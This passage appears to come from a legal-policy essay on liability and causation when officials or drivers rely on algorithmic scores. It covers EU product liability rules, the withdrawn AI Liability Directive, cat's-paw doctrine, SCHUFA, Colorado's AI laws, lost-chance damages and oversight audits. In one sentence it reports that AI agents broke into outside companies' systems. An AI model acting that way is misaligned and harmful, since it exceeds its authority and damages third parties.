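Under *Coffman*, a manufacturer can rebut the presumption by showing that the employer would neither have acted on a warning nor allowed its workers to protect themselves. Because the agency stands between the software company and the official, the company could similarly defend itself with evidence that the agency never passed warnings on. The agency could reply that it had received none. A court could keep the claimant from losing to both by refusing to let the company and the agency rely on each other's breach.

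### The new product liability directive

The EU's most important new presumptions are in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which makes manufacturers liable for defective products, expressly including software, without proof of fault. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers products placed on the market or put into service from that day, because a correction in May 2026 changed "after 9 December" to "after 8 December". The 1985 directive still applies to older products, including fraud-detection software that an agency already uses.

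The claimant starts with the burden of proving the defect, the damage and the causal link. Articles 9 and 10 then make this easier in several ways:

- **Disclosure.** A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can obtain relevant evidence from the defendant, within limits of necessity, proportionality and confidentiality. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
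- **Breach of safety rules.** The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- **Typical harm.** Once the defect is established, the court presumes the causal link if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
- **Excessive difficulty.** If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, for example because of technical complexity, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that what it presumes is likely.

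The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

If a patient is injured after a family doctor adopts an AI assistant's wrong diagnosis, and the patient proves that the assistant was defective, the court would presume that the defect caused the injury, because such an injury seems typical of the defect. The presumption covers every step from the defect to the injury, including the doctor's decision. The company would then have to disprove the link, but the range of 30% to 100% from the family doctors' experiment is too wide to prove or disprove it.

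The company also cannot reduce the patient's compensation by blaming the doctor for missing the error. Under Article 13, its liability to the patient for a defective tool stays the same even if a third party's act or omission contributed to the damage.

The last presumption, for excessive difficulty, may help claimants less than it appears to. If "likely" means more likely than not, a claimant in England who met that test would already have won under the ordinary civil standard. The presumption would help more in countries with a stricter standard, such as Germany. *Liability for defective products* (2024), an official summary by the European Parliament, describes the presumption as requiring the claimant to prove only a likelihood.

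Once the AI Act's oversight rules apply, breaching them may trigger the presumption of a defect, if courts accept that they are safety requirements. Article 9's disclosure rule applies only to the defendant, which will normally be the software company, but the log showing whether the doctor opened the patient's history probably belongs to the clinic.

Little of this helps the benefits claimant, because the directive does not cover purely financial losses such as lost benefits and rent arrears. Article 6 covers only death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover discrimination either, so a job applicant whom a recruiter rejects because of a biased ranking has no claim under the directive for the rejection alone. A benefits claimant who developed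 clinical depression after losing the payments might have a claim, and could then recover material losses that resulted from the illness, but would first have to persuade a court that fraud software can be unsafe in the relevant sense. For everything else, claimants can still rely on other grounds of liability in national law, which have their own rules on proof.

### The abandoned AI Liability Directive and the attempt to revive it

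The Commission meant to fill that gap with its 2022 proposal, which was open to any kind of damage that national law compensates, including discrimination. Its main presumption would have connected the defendant's fault to the AI system's output. To use it, a claimant would have had to show three things:

1. The defendant breached a duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.
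2. The breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output.
3. The output gave rise to the damage.

Suppose the software company had tested its software on poor-quality data, in breach of the AI Act, and the software mixed up two people's wages. The court could have presumed that the breach led to the wrong score. The claimant would still have had to prove that the wrong score led to the stopped payments, which depends on the official's reasoning. Recital 15 might have excluded the case altogether, because the software only advised the official.

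The proposal was even less suited to claims about poor oversight. It listed failure to design a system for effective human oversight among the breaches that could trigger the presumption. But poor oversight usually affects what a person does with an output, and even a perfectly designed warning would not have corrected the wrong score. Because such a breach would seldom have influenced the output, the second condition would have defeated many of the claims that the list seemed to allow.

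Its disclosure rules might have helped the benefits claimant more, again unless recital 15 excluded the case. A court could have ordered the provider or deployer of a high-risk system to hand over evidence about it, even before the claimant sued and, if necessary, when that party was not the defendant. Such an order could have produced the agency's own records of how officials used the scores. A defendant that disobeyed would have been presumed to have breached its duty of care.

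The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law and make the economy more competitive. The debate revived in 2026 after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems. On 22 October, the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over the issue in the European Parliament (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

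Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies to the maker of an exploding phone charger and wanted a liability act that also covers the development and testing of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, had led the Parliament's work on the package that delayed part of the AI Act. She replied that the Greens and Socialists were living on "a completely different planet" and that the EU already has a full rulebook.

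A week before Kokalari, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had similarly said that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. The division does not follow party lines exactly. Axel Voss, a German in the centre-right group, is one of the members who have pointed to gaps in the law, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit. Uuk named him in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI*, an interview for Tech Policy Press (Jahangir, 2026).

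Kokalari's argument is a weak answer to people who want compensation, since the AI Act gives them no right to damages. But the case for reviving the 2022 text now rests largely on agents that act without anyone's approval. When an agent breaks into a company's network, no official reviews its output before the damage is done, so a presumption linking the developer's fault to the agent's behaviour could remove the hardest part of the proof. Reviving the text unchanged would help the benefits claimant much less.

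## Legal tests that ask for influence, not a changed outcome

Some legal rules replace the but-for test instead of shifting the burden of proof. Under these rules, the claim depends on whether the score influenced the official, or how strongly, even if the payments might have stopped anyway. The tests that are hardest for a claimant to meet also require a bad motive, and the easiest require only that the score could have mattered.

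### Advice with a hidden motive

Courts have long dealt with innocent people who act on tainted advice. The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Royal Mail Group Ltd v Jhuti* (2019) describes an employee, Ms Jhuti, who reported wrongdoing during her trial period. Her line manager responded by bullying her and creating a false picture of her performance. Royal Mail then appointed someone else to decide whether to dismiss her. Ms Jhuti was off work with stress and could not give her side. The decision-maker had no reason to doubt the manager's material and dismissed her for poor performance.

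A dismissal is automatically unfair under British law if whistleblowing was the only or main reason for it. Ms Jhuti lost her claim under this rule in the Court of Appeal, which considered only what was in the decision-maker's mind. The Supreme Court held that if a manager above the employee decides she should go for one reason but hides it behind an invented one, which the decision-maker then adopts, the manager's hidden reason counts as the reason for the dismissal. It called the facts extreme and said that courts generally need to look only at the decision-maker's own reason.

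The American version, the "cat's paw" doctrine, is easier to satisfy. It is named after a fable in which a monkey gets a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire. Staub was a hospital employee and military reservist whose supervisors resented his military duties. One of them told a vice-president in human resources that he had violated a warning, and she fired him. Staub said the incident behind the warning was made up. A jury awarded him $57,640, but an appeals court overturned the award because the vice-president had relied on more than the supervisors' advice.

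In 2011, the US Supreme Court ruled for Staub. According to the passage quoted in the National Law Review's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital*, the employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of hostility to military service and intends the act to lead to a penalty such as dismissal, and if the act is a proximate cause of that penalty. A harm can have several proximate causes, meaning causes close enough to it for the law to attach responsibility to them. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2011) notes that the final decision-maker's own judgement does not break the causal link, and that an independent investigation does not automatically protect the employer. It has to show that the dismissal was entirely justified apart from the biased report.

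Both doctrines would help a benefits claimant if a manager who disliked them had entered false earnings to raise the score. They might also help if a manager had made nationality a risk factor out of hostility to foreigners, intending the scores to stop their payments. In each case, a person has the motive and influences the official through the software.

They do not help when the software has mixed up two people's wages, because software has no hostility or intent, and the company's programmers did not want this claimant to lose money. A programmer who carelessly trains a model on discriminatory data does not intend such a loss either. The claimant can use only the reasoning about causation, which is that an official's own judgement need not break the link between a bad input and the decision.

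Justice Samuel Alito's separate opinion in *Staub* fits software better. As the Federalist Society summarises it, he would have held employers liable only where the decision-maker "merely rubberstamps" a biased recommendation, or is on notice of possible bias and does not investigate. He meant this as a narrower rule, and it still assumes a biased supervisor, but it depends on how the decision-maker behaved, which a court can also examine when the advice comes from software. An official who stops payments five seconds after seeing a score has rubber-stamped it, and one who knew that the software confused people with the same name was on notice.

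### When a bad reason only has to play a part

Staub sued under a statute that makes an employer liable if military service was "a motivating factor" in its action, even if it was not the only reason or the main one. But the employer escapes liability altogether if it proves that it would have done the same anyway, so but-for causation still matters.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act is the main American law against discrimination at work. Since 1991, an employee has been able to establish a violation by showing that race, colour, religion, sex or national origin was a motivating factor, even if the employer had other reasons. If the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, it is still liable, but the court cannot award damages or order it to hire or reinstate anyone. The employee can still get a declaration that the employer broke the law, some kinds of court order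 and legal fees.

Suppose a similar rule covered benefits, and an official counted nationality against a claimant alongside the unexplained deposit. If the agency proved that the official would have stopped the payments over the deposit alone, the claimant would win the case but would not recover the €2,700 in lost payments. That seems sensible, because the agency wronged the claimant by counting their nationality, but repaying the money would leave them better off than if the agency had obeyed the law.

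The rule is harder to apply if nationality affected only the score. If the official did not know how the software calculated the score, nationality was not a factor in the official's own reasoning, and the claimant needs some way to attribute the software's use of nationality to the agency. The rule also does not cover an accidental mix-up of wages, because carelessness is not a prohibited reason. The Supreme Court has refused to extend the rule to age discrimination claims or to retaliation claims under Title VII itself, so employees bringing those claims must still prove but-for causation.

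### Strong reliance on a score

European data protection law has a test that does not depend on motive. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An agency would normally reply that an official makes its decisions, so they are not solely automated. The CJEU's 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, the German credit agency (case C-634/21), weakens that reply.

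A woman whose bank had refused her a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general explanation but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the law would leave a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would have no duty to.

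Laux and Ruschemeier think automation bias has most influence in a similar situation, where an institution relies on a human decision but a machine in fact directs it. The test does not require bias, though, because a bank that follows an excellent score for good reasons also draws strongly on it.

The claimant has to prove that the bank relied strongly on the score, but not that it would have granted the loan with a different one. In *SCHUFA*, the evidence of reliance was the referring German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. In the benefits office, similar evidence might be that officials stop payments to 95 of every 100 claimants who score above 90.

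Even that would not quite prove strong reliance. As with override rates, proof depends on how often officials follow the score when the rest of the file contradicts it.

It is less clear how a court should treat one official who departs from the pattern. For example, an official might spend an hour on the file and phone the claimant, even though nearly everyone else in the office follows the score. The CJEU did not have to decide such a case. The claimant can rely on the pattern if the test concerns the score's usual effect, but if it concerns this particular decision, the agency can answer with the log of the time spent and the record of the call. The first reading suits claims about how the score was calculated, because the scoring company finishes its work before anyone knows which official will read the result.

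The *SCHUFA* ruling best fits benefits agencies that receive scores calculated by an outside company, though it concerned contracts rather than public benefits. An agency that runs the software itself is more vulnerable to the simpler argument that its officials' approval is a formality and its own decisions are therefore automated.

A successful claimant gets information about the logic of the decision and, where the law permits automated decisions, safeguards that usually include human review. Compensation is harder to get because the regulation requires a causal link between the infringement and the damage. If the infringement was the lack of a real human decision, the court has to ask what a human would have decided.

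### A score that could have mattered

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 set a lower threshold. Its duties applied to AI systems that made an important decision about someone or were a "substantial factor" in one. The Act defined a substantial factor as something generated by an AI system that assisted in making the decision and was capable of altering the outcome. A fraud score that an official consulted would almost always qualify. Even if the official gave the score only a little weight and would have stopped the payments over the deposit anyway, the score still assisted in making the decision and was capable of altering the outcome.

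On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a law that will replace the one containing that definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) attributes the change to industry pressure, a lawsuit by the AI company xAI and complaints that the original was too complex. The new law covers decisions made from 1 January 2027, though the law firm warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay it.

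The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when an automated output "materially influenced" the decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor, and it must affect the outcome. The definition counts "scoring" and "recommending" as ways of affecting an outcome, along with anything else that meaningfully alters how someone makes the decision, so the second condition may be broader than the but-for test it resembles. If the official would have stopped the payments because of the deposit even without the score, the score had no material influence on a strict reading, but it did on a broad reading because the official used it to decide.

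The broad reading is more practical because, if the decision goes against someone, the organisation must explain within 30 days what part the software played. It could not meet that deadline if it first had to work out what its employee would have decided without it. The state's attorney general may settle the point by rules, which can include presumptions and "objective indicators" of influence.

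The new law may not protect the benefits claimant under either reading. It covers public benefits but excludes activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention. The exclusion also mentions identity checks, monitoring and "reporting controls required under state or federal law", and it is uncertain whether the legal requirement in that last phrase limits the whole exclusion. If it doesn't, the agency's score could fall outside the law because it measures the risk of fraud, even though the law would cover it if it measured need.

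### Dividing fault between the person and the manufacturer

Under Colorado's new law, courts also divide liability according to relative fault when both the developer and the user of a tool are at fault in a discrimination claim. Juries in many American states already do this in accident cases, and one jury has done it in a case about over-reliance on automation.

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. In August 2025, a jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

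The jury had evidence that McGee relied on the car, because he testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that Judge Beth Bloom cited that testimony as a reason why his admitted fault did not automatically make him solely responsible. The evidence about other drivers was weaker. The judge's pretrial order (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) records that the plaintiffs' expert, Mary Cummings, blamed McGee's complacency and confusion but had no empirical data showing that the name "Autopilot" or Tesla's on-screen message confused users. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself.

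Cummings also thought that the changes Tesla later made in a recall would "probably" have prevented the crash, because McGee would "probably" have been suspended from using Autopilot that day. She could make this counterfactual judgment because the recall specified what would have been different. A claimant who complains only that an official was "over-reliant" gives an expert much less basis for such a judgment.

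The 33% is Tesla's share of fault, not a 33% chance that Tesla caused the crash. Under Florida law, the jury divides responsibility only after finding that a defect or an inadequate warning caused the injury. A claimant therefore still faces the but-for question, but the court does not have to choose between the human and the machine. If a court divided the benefits claimant's €2,700 in the same way, the agency would owe €1,809 and the software company €891.

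The division can leave victims without full compensation. McGee was not a defendant, and Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million of an implied total of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Judge Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026 and said the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla's appeal is pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to reverse the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation.

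The US Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups support Tesla in *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026). They point out that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that the plaintiffs identified no car on sale in 2019 that would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs said the Tesla should have had limits on where Autopilot worked, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The groups reply that such braking might stop the car for imaginary hazards and cause other collisions.

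That is a serious argument about whether the car was defective. It is less persuasive as a reason to end the inquiry at the driver's recklessness, because a camera that checks whether drivers are watching is meant for drivers who aren't. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* warns of the opposite result, in which the human becomes a "liability sponge". After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, while the company settled with the victim's family. Dividing fault at least makes a court consider both the driver and the company.

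### Paying for a lost chance

A court can also avoid an all-or-nothing result by compensating the claimant for losing the chance of a good decision. In *Chaplin v Hicks*, an English case from 1911, the organiser of a beauty competition failed to give one of the 50 finalists proper notice of her interview. Twelve finalists would win a prize. Nobody could say whether she would have been among them, but the Court of Appeal upheld an award of £100 for the lost chance.

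English courts award damages for a lost chance only in some cases. In *Hotson*, a 1987 medical case, a boy had a 25% chance of avoiding permanent disability before a hospital delayed his treatment. The trial judge awarded him a quarter of his damages, but the House of Lords overturned the award. Under *Allied Maples*, a 1995 case, however, a claimant whose loss depends on what a third party would have decided can recover damages in proportion to the chance, provided it was real and substantial.

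That distinction could matter a great deal to the benefits claimant, even though the evidence would be the same against either defendant. In a claim against the software company, the official is a third party, so a court could award a share of the €2,700. The claimant would first have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, which is difficult for purely financial losses. In a claim against the agency, the official is the defendant's own employee, and a court following *Bolitho* would ask what the official would more likely than not have done.

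The share is easy to miscalculate. At the earlier error rates of 50% with a wrong score and 30% with a correct one, if 100 claimants who should have kept their payments receive wrong scores, 50 lose them. Assuming that a wrong score never prevents a mistake, the scores caused 20 of those losses, or €54,000 of harm. The table shows what happens if all 50 sue.

| What the court awards | Each claimant receives | The company pays |
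|---|---|---|
| Everything or nothing, on what is more likely than not | €0 | €0 |
| The fall in the chance of keeping the payments (from 70% to 50%) | €540 | €27,000 |
| The chance that the wrong score caused the loss (20 in 50) | €1,080 | €54,000 |

The fall in each person's chance is the more obvious measure, and Massachusetts's highest court uses it in medical cases. Under that measure, the company here would pay for only half of the harm, because the other 50 people, whose chances fell just as much, kept their payments and have nothing to sue for. The last row uses the probability of necessity, which gives the right total. It also avoids the sudden jump from no damages to full damages that the doubling-of-risk rule creates.

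A flat percentage still divides the right total incorrectly. The 20 claimants whom the scores harmed get €1,080 each instead of €2,700, and the other 30 get €1,080 each for a loss they would have suffered anyway. That may be the best available result if nobody can tell the two groups apart, but it ignores good evidence if logs or notes can separate them.

If wrong scores sometimes prevent mistakes, courts would also face a range of possible awards, from €1,080 to €2,700, because the probability of necessity could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. A court could award the lower amount and accept that it may be too little. That is a smaller error than awarding nothing when the true probability is 100%.

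### Does every consulted system become a cause?

The main objection to tests of influence is that they are too easy to meet. An official who looks at a score will usually give it some weight, and almost any score could alter some decision. The law firm Ogletree Deakins made a similar complaint about *Staub* in *Decisionmaker's Lack Of Discriminatory Motive Is Not Essential*, reading the majority opinion as allowing liability wherever there is discriminatory hostility in the chain of decision-making. That overstates the ruling, which also requires intent and proximate cause, but the objection is stronger against a test like Colorado's old one, which required neither.

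Influence alone rarely makes anyone liable. The claimant must normally also prove a faulty score, a breach of duty or unlawful discrimination. For example, if a correct score leads an official to stop a fraudster's payments, the score has influenced the decision, but nobody owes the fraudster anything. Every consulted system may therefore be a cause in a weak sense without its maker having to pay compensation.

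The objection is much stronger when the score was wrong but had little influence on the decision. Suppose the official gave a wrong score 5% of the weight and relied on the deposit for the rest. If any influence were enough for full damages, the software company would owe €2,700 for a loss it almost certainly did not cause. It would owe the same as a company whose wrong score determined the outcome, so it would gain nothing by warning officials to treat scores as a small part of the evidence.

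Low thresholds can also change what officials write down. If mentioning the score in a decision letter creates liability, officials will stop mentioning it, and claimants will lose some of their best evidence. An agency might instead attach a standard notice about software to every letter, so nobody would learn which decisions the score had affected.

The threshold should therefore depend on the remedy. An explanation or a second look at the file takes little work, and the person affected needs it before anyone can know whether the score changed the result, so it makes sense to require one whenever an official used the score. A court can reasonably declare that the agency discriminated on proof that a prohibited reason played some part in the decision. Full compensation for lost payments is meant to put the claimant where they would have been without the wrong, so the court needs some estimate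 of what would have happened.

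## What regulators can require without proving causation

A regulator who wants the benefits agency to oversee its software better does not have to work out what would have happened to any one claimant. An inspector can visit the office before anyone loses money, examine how officials use the score and ask for changes. The inspector needs to know whether the screen, training, caseload and rules for departing from a score together let officials catch errors, and can judge that from hundreds of decisions.

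### How much Article 14 demands

The software company could put one sentence about over-reliance in its manual and say it has made overseers aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty this way. They argue that Article 14 requires measures that make the bias less likely, because its opening paragraph says people must be able to oversee the system "effectively". In their view, that requirement is meaningless if nobody checks whether the warnings work.

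Laux and Ruschemeier have the better reading. The company can reply that paragraph 4 requires it only to enable awareness, and only "as appropriate and proportionate", but under paragraph 2 the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. A warning that changes nobody's behaviour does not serve that purpose, and warnings can fail, as the one in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment did.

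On this reading, the company would not be in breach every time an official missed an error. Suppose it could have sold either of two screens. One shows a warning above the score, and officials using it in a trial catch 30 of 100 wrong scores. The other shows the recorded wages beside the claimant's payslips, and officials using it catch 70. If the second screen costs little more, an authority could fairly say that the first did not allow effective oversight.

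However, the Act sets no threshold for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and that a company can defend almost any design in hindsight as the best available.

### The provider has the duty, the deployer has the caseload

Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties, although the bias occurs in the deployer's office. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls how many files its officials handle, how much training they get and whether anyone holds them accountable for mistakes. They attribute this mismatch to European product safety law, which focuses on the manufacturer.

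Suppose officials miss 30 of every 100 wrong scores when they have half an hour for each file, and 70 when they have 15 minutes. The software is the same, so an authority could hardly fine the company that made it for the difference. The authority would have to argue that the "necessary support" an agency owes these officials under Article 26 of the EU AI Act includes enough time. This argument is sensible, but no court can have tested it because the duty does not apply yet.

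The split may also give providers the wrong incentive. A company that fears a fine for over-reliance could display doubts beside every score so that officials reject more scores. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the harm from rejecting good advice would fall on the agency and the people it decides about.

### A standard that keeps up with the research

Laux and Ruschemeier want the Act's technical standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. Providers, and ideally deployers, would have to keep up with new findings even before the standards are amended. If new experiments showed that a list of persuasive reasons makes people accept more wrong scores, a company that displays such lists would have to respond. The reference would also cover other biases, including the tendency to distrust algorithms.

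They suggest that testing every oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but they doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would impose the cost. Their cheaper option is a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. However, the research findings are sometimes mixed. Both heavy and light workloads may encourage over-reliance, so a company could comply with the clause and still not know how many files an official should handle. The clause would be more useful for ruling out measures that have repeatedly failed.

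The wording of the standard matters because a high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. The European Commission has requested standards on human oversight, among other subjects, according to its *General FAQ*. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August, according to the European Parliament. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional fast track. If the public enquiry on a draft goes well, they skip the final formal vote and leave any comments for the next version.

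The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, reached the enquiry stage in 2026. Its table of contents, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists clauses on "Awareness of automation bias" and "Testing for automation bias", neither longer than a page. Another clause covers measures that deployers carry out. But according to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so an agency that buys finished software is not its main audience.

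The German enquiry closed on 7 October 2026, according to DIN, and the standard was still in preparation later that month. If the fast track applies to it, anyone who used the enquiry to ask for a state-of-research clause may have to wait for the second edition. Outsiders also find the drafting hard to follow. On 27 November, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Until the standards arrive, companies can use the recommendations in national guides such as the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI agency.

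### When the provider decides whether its system has influence

Some systems are exempt from these duties. Under Article 6(3), a system used in a listed field such as public benefits is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The provider assesses this itself before selling the system, and no authority reviews the assessment in advance.

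The fraud score could not qualify for this exemption, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people. Suppose the company also sells a tool that compares an official's finished draft with earlier decisions and flags unusual ones. Article 6(3)(c) exempts a tool that detects such deviations if it is not meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment "without proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can make the official follow the flag anyway, and that it is unclear how anyone could prove that the tool had no influence. The company would therefore have to answer the counterfactual question itself when deciding whether its tool is exempt.

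This tool leaves unusually good evidence because the official has already written a decision when the flag appears. If officials change 90 of 200 flagged drafts but only 6 of 200 similar drafts without a flag, the tool plainly influences decisions. The company could still reply that a proper review took place each time. Laux and Ruschemeier would let providers claim the exemption only after checking whether their safeguards meet the automation bias provision in Article 14. The company would then at least have to address the question in writing, though it would still be assessing itself.

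### What data protection inspectors look for

Data protection authorities have dealt with a similar question for years. European law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so they must judge whether a human was meaningfully involved. Their criteria already apply, and an inspector can use most of them without a disputed case.

The EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as practical advice rather than legal interpretation. The paper calls oversight meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and effective if it tangibly improves outcomes. It recommends regular external audits and advises agencies to treat a system as automated by default wherever staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

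One of its examples shows why a right to override is not enough. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but they had too many clients and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above. An inspector who read only the rules would have missed how little human oversight there was in practice, and would have needed to ask advisers what happened when they disagreed with the algorithm.

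The Dutch data protection authority (AP) released a draft guide, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), for comment in March 2025 and published the final version that July. The Dutch government notice *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (Digital Government, 2025) describes the guide as a set of guidelines for making decisions thoughtfully and avoiding unintended discrimination. The guide's questions cover people, technology and design, process, and governance.

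In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, and requires considering how far profiling produced the result. Under earlier guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, reviewers must actively weigh a recommendation and have the authority and competence to reject it. According to *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022), the regulator also warned in its 2020 guidance that decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with the system too often.

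| Guidance | What an inspector could check in the benefits office |
|---|---|
| EDPS | How often officials follow the score without question; whether they see it before or after forming a view; whether the screen and the time allowed let them intervene; whether training and managers encourage disagreement |
| AP | Whether officials consider facts the software ignored and understand how it works; whether the screen puts the score in context; whether the review comes at a suitable point in the process; what managers do to support it |
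| UK law and guidance | Whether officials can and do reject scores; whether they consider other evidence; how far the decision came from profiling |

None of these checks requires proof that a score changed a particular decision. A high agreement rate proves little on its own, as with VioGén. An agency could also lower its rate by overriding scores at random.

AP has already used this approach on an agency much like the one in the example. In August 2025, it wrote to the Dutch tax authority and attached an explanation. *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025) describes the authority's tools for selecting cases for extra attention. The authority was using more than 100 of them, the oldest from the mid-1990s. The tax authority said that more than three quarters involved some human intervention. Almost 15% involved none, and for a few this was unknown. Staff had tested only a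 very small number for bias.

The AP did not have to identify a taxpayer harmed by a tool. It told the tax authority to assess whether the human intervention was meaningful, and asked for a plan by 1 December 2025. It did not impose a fine, so the case shows how easily a regulator can start such an inquiry rather than how much it can achieve. The case also shows that merely stating that "a human is involved" is little evidence that the involvement is meaningful.

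### Writing down a judgment before seeing the score

A regulator could go further and ask the agency to record, during its ordinary work, what officials would decide without the software's score. The simplest method is to have officials read the file and enter a provisional decision before they see the score. The EDPS suggests this for non-urgent work, as a way to detect automation bias.

Suppose the official reads the claimant's file and enters "keep paying, ask about the deposit". The wrong score of 92 then appears, and the official stops the payments. The agency now has a record of what this official would have decided about this claimant without the score, made before anyone had a reason to lie about it. If the provisional decision had been to stop the payments, the record would have helped the software company almost as much, by suggesting that the score did not change the decision.

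The company could argue that the official simply had second thoughts. Regulators can test that claim against other files. Suppose officials reverse 4 in 100 provisional decisions to keep paying after they see a correct score, and 40 in 100 after they see a wrongly high one. If the files are otherwise similar, at least 90% of the reversals after wrong scores happened because the scores were wrong. But even a clear reversal does not prove automation bias, since an official may be right to reconsider when reliable software disagrees.

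An extra minute on each of 10,000 files would take 167 hours and cost about €6,700, at the €40 an hour assumed earlier for officials' time. That is far less than the cost of a one-day re-enactment of a single decision. But if officials currently use the score to avoid reading most of the file, the agency would also lose the time this saves. Ten more minutes on each file would cost about €67,000.

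Recording provisional decisions also changes the process being measured. Green cites experiments in which asking people for a preliminary decision improved the results of working with an algorithm, so the records would describe a better process than the one used before. And if officials receive only high-scoring files, they know roughly what the score is before they open the file. The agency would have to mix in some low-scoring files for officials' provisional decisions to show much about how they would decide without the score.

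### Hiding the score at random

Kosuke Imai and colleagues tested this method in Dane County, Wisconsin, and published the results in 2023 in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*. A judge decided whether newly arrested people could go home before trial without paying cash bail. Software estimated the risk that each person would miss a court date or commit a new crime, but the judge saw the estimates only in randomly chosen cases. Across 1,891 cases, showing the estimates had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

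That result would be fairly useful to the county and useless to a defendant who claims that a wrong estimate led to cash bail. It does not rule out influence in an individual case, because opposite effects on different defendants could cancel out.

Random assignment alone could not show whether the judge's decisions were good, because that depended on what each defendant would have done if released and if detained, and the researchers could observe only one of the two. They divided defendants into those who would offend only if released, those who would offend either way and those who would not offend. Nobody can tell which group a given defendant belongs to, but with further assumptions the researchers could estimate the software's average effect on decisions about each group. A later analysis of the same experiment found that the recommendations did not make the judge's bail decisions more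 accurate.

The benefits agency could hide one score in ten. Suppose it later discovers that the wage mix-up affected 200 claimants, none of whom should have lost their payments. Officials saw the score for 180 of them and stopped payments to 108 (60%). They did not see it for the other 20 and stopped payments to 4 (20%). For someone among the 108, the probability that seeing the score made the difference is at least (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.60, or 67%.

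That would be enough for a court that accepts statistics, but 20 people is a small group. Their true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 44%, which would put the lower bound between 90% and 27%. The agency could get a firmer figure by hiding more scores, but if visible scores help officials catch two extra frauds in every 100 files, hiding them in 1,000 files would let about 20 more through. Some people will also object to the agency treating similar claimants differently by lottery. The best answer is that the agency doesn't know which group it is treating worse until someone runs the experiment.

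### Planting known errors

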